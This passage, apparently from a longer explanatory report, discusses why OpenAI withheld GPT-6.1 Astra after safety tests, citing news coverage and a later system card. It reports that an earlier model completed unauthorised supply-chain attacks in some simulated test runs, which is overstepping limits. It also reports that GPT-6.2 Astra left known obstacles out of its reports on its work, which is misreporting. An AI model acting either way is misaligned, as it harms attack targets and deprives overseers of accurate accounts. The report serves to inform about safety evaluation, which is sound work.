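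According to these reports, OpenAI based its decision on the model's behaviour in internal tests. None of the reports mentions evidence from inside the network. OpenAI seems to have used both a fixed standard and a comparison with the previous model, but the reports don't give the model's scores or the score required, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at finishing difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits, so a single score that rewarded completed tasks might have favoured the model that OpenAI rejected.

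Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* mentions the decision alongside a British government test of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute tested that model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it reportedly completed unauthorised supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway, with safeguards, so this result alone can't explain why it held back GPT-6.1.

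On November 17, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a later version that it did release. Citing the card, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. Doing worse than an earlier model on one measure of honesty was therefore not enough, by itself, to stop a release.
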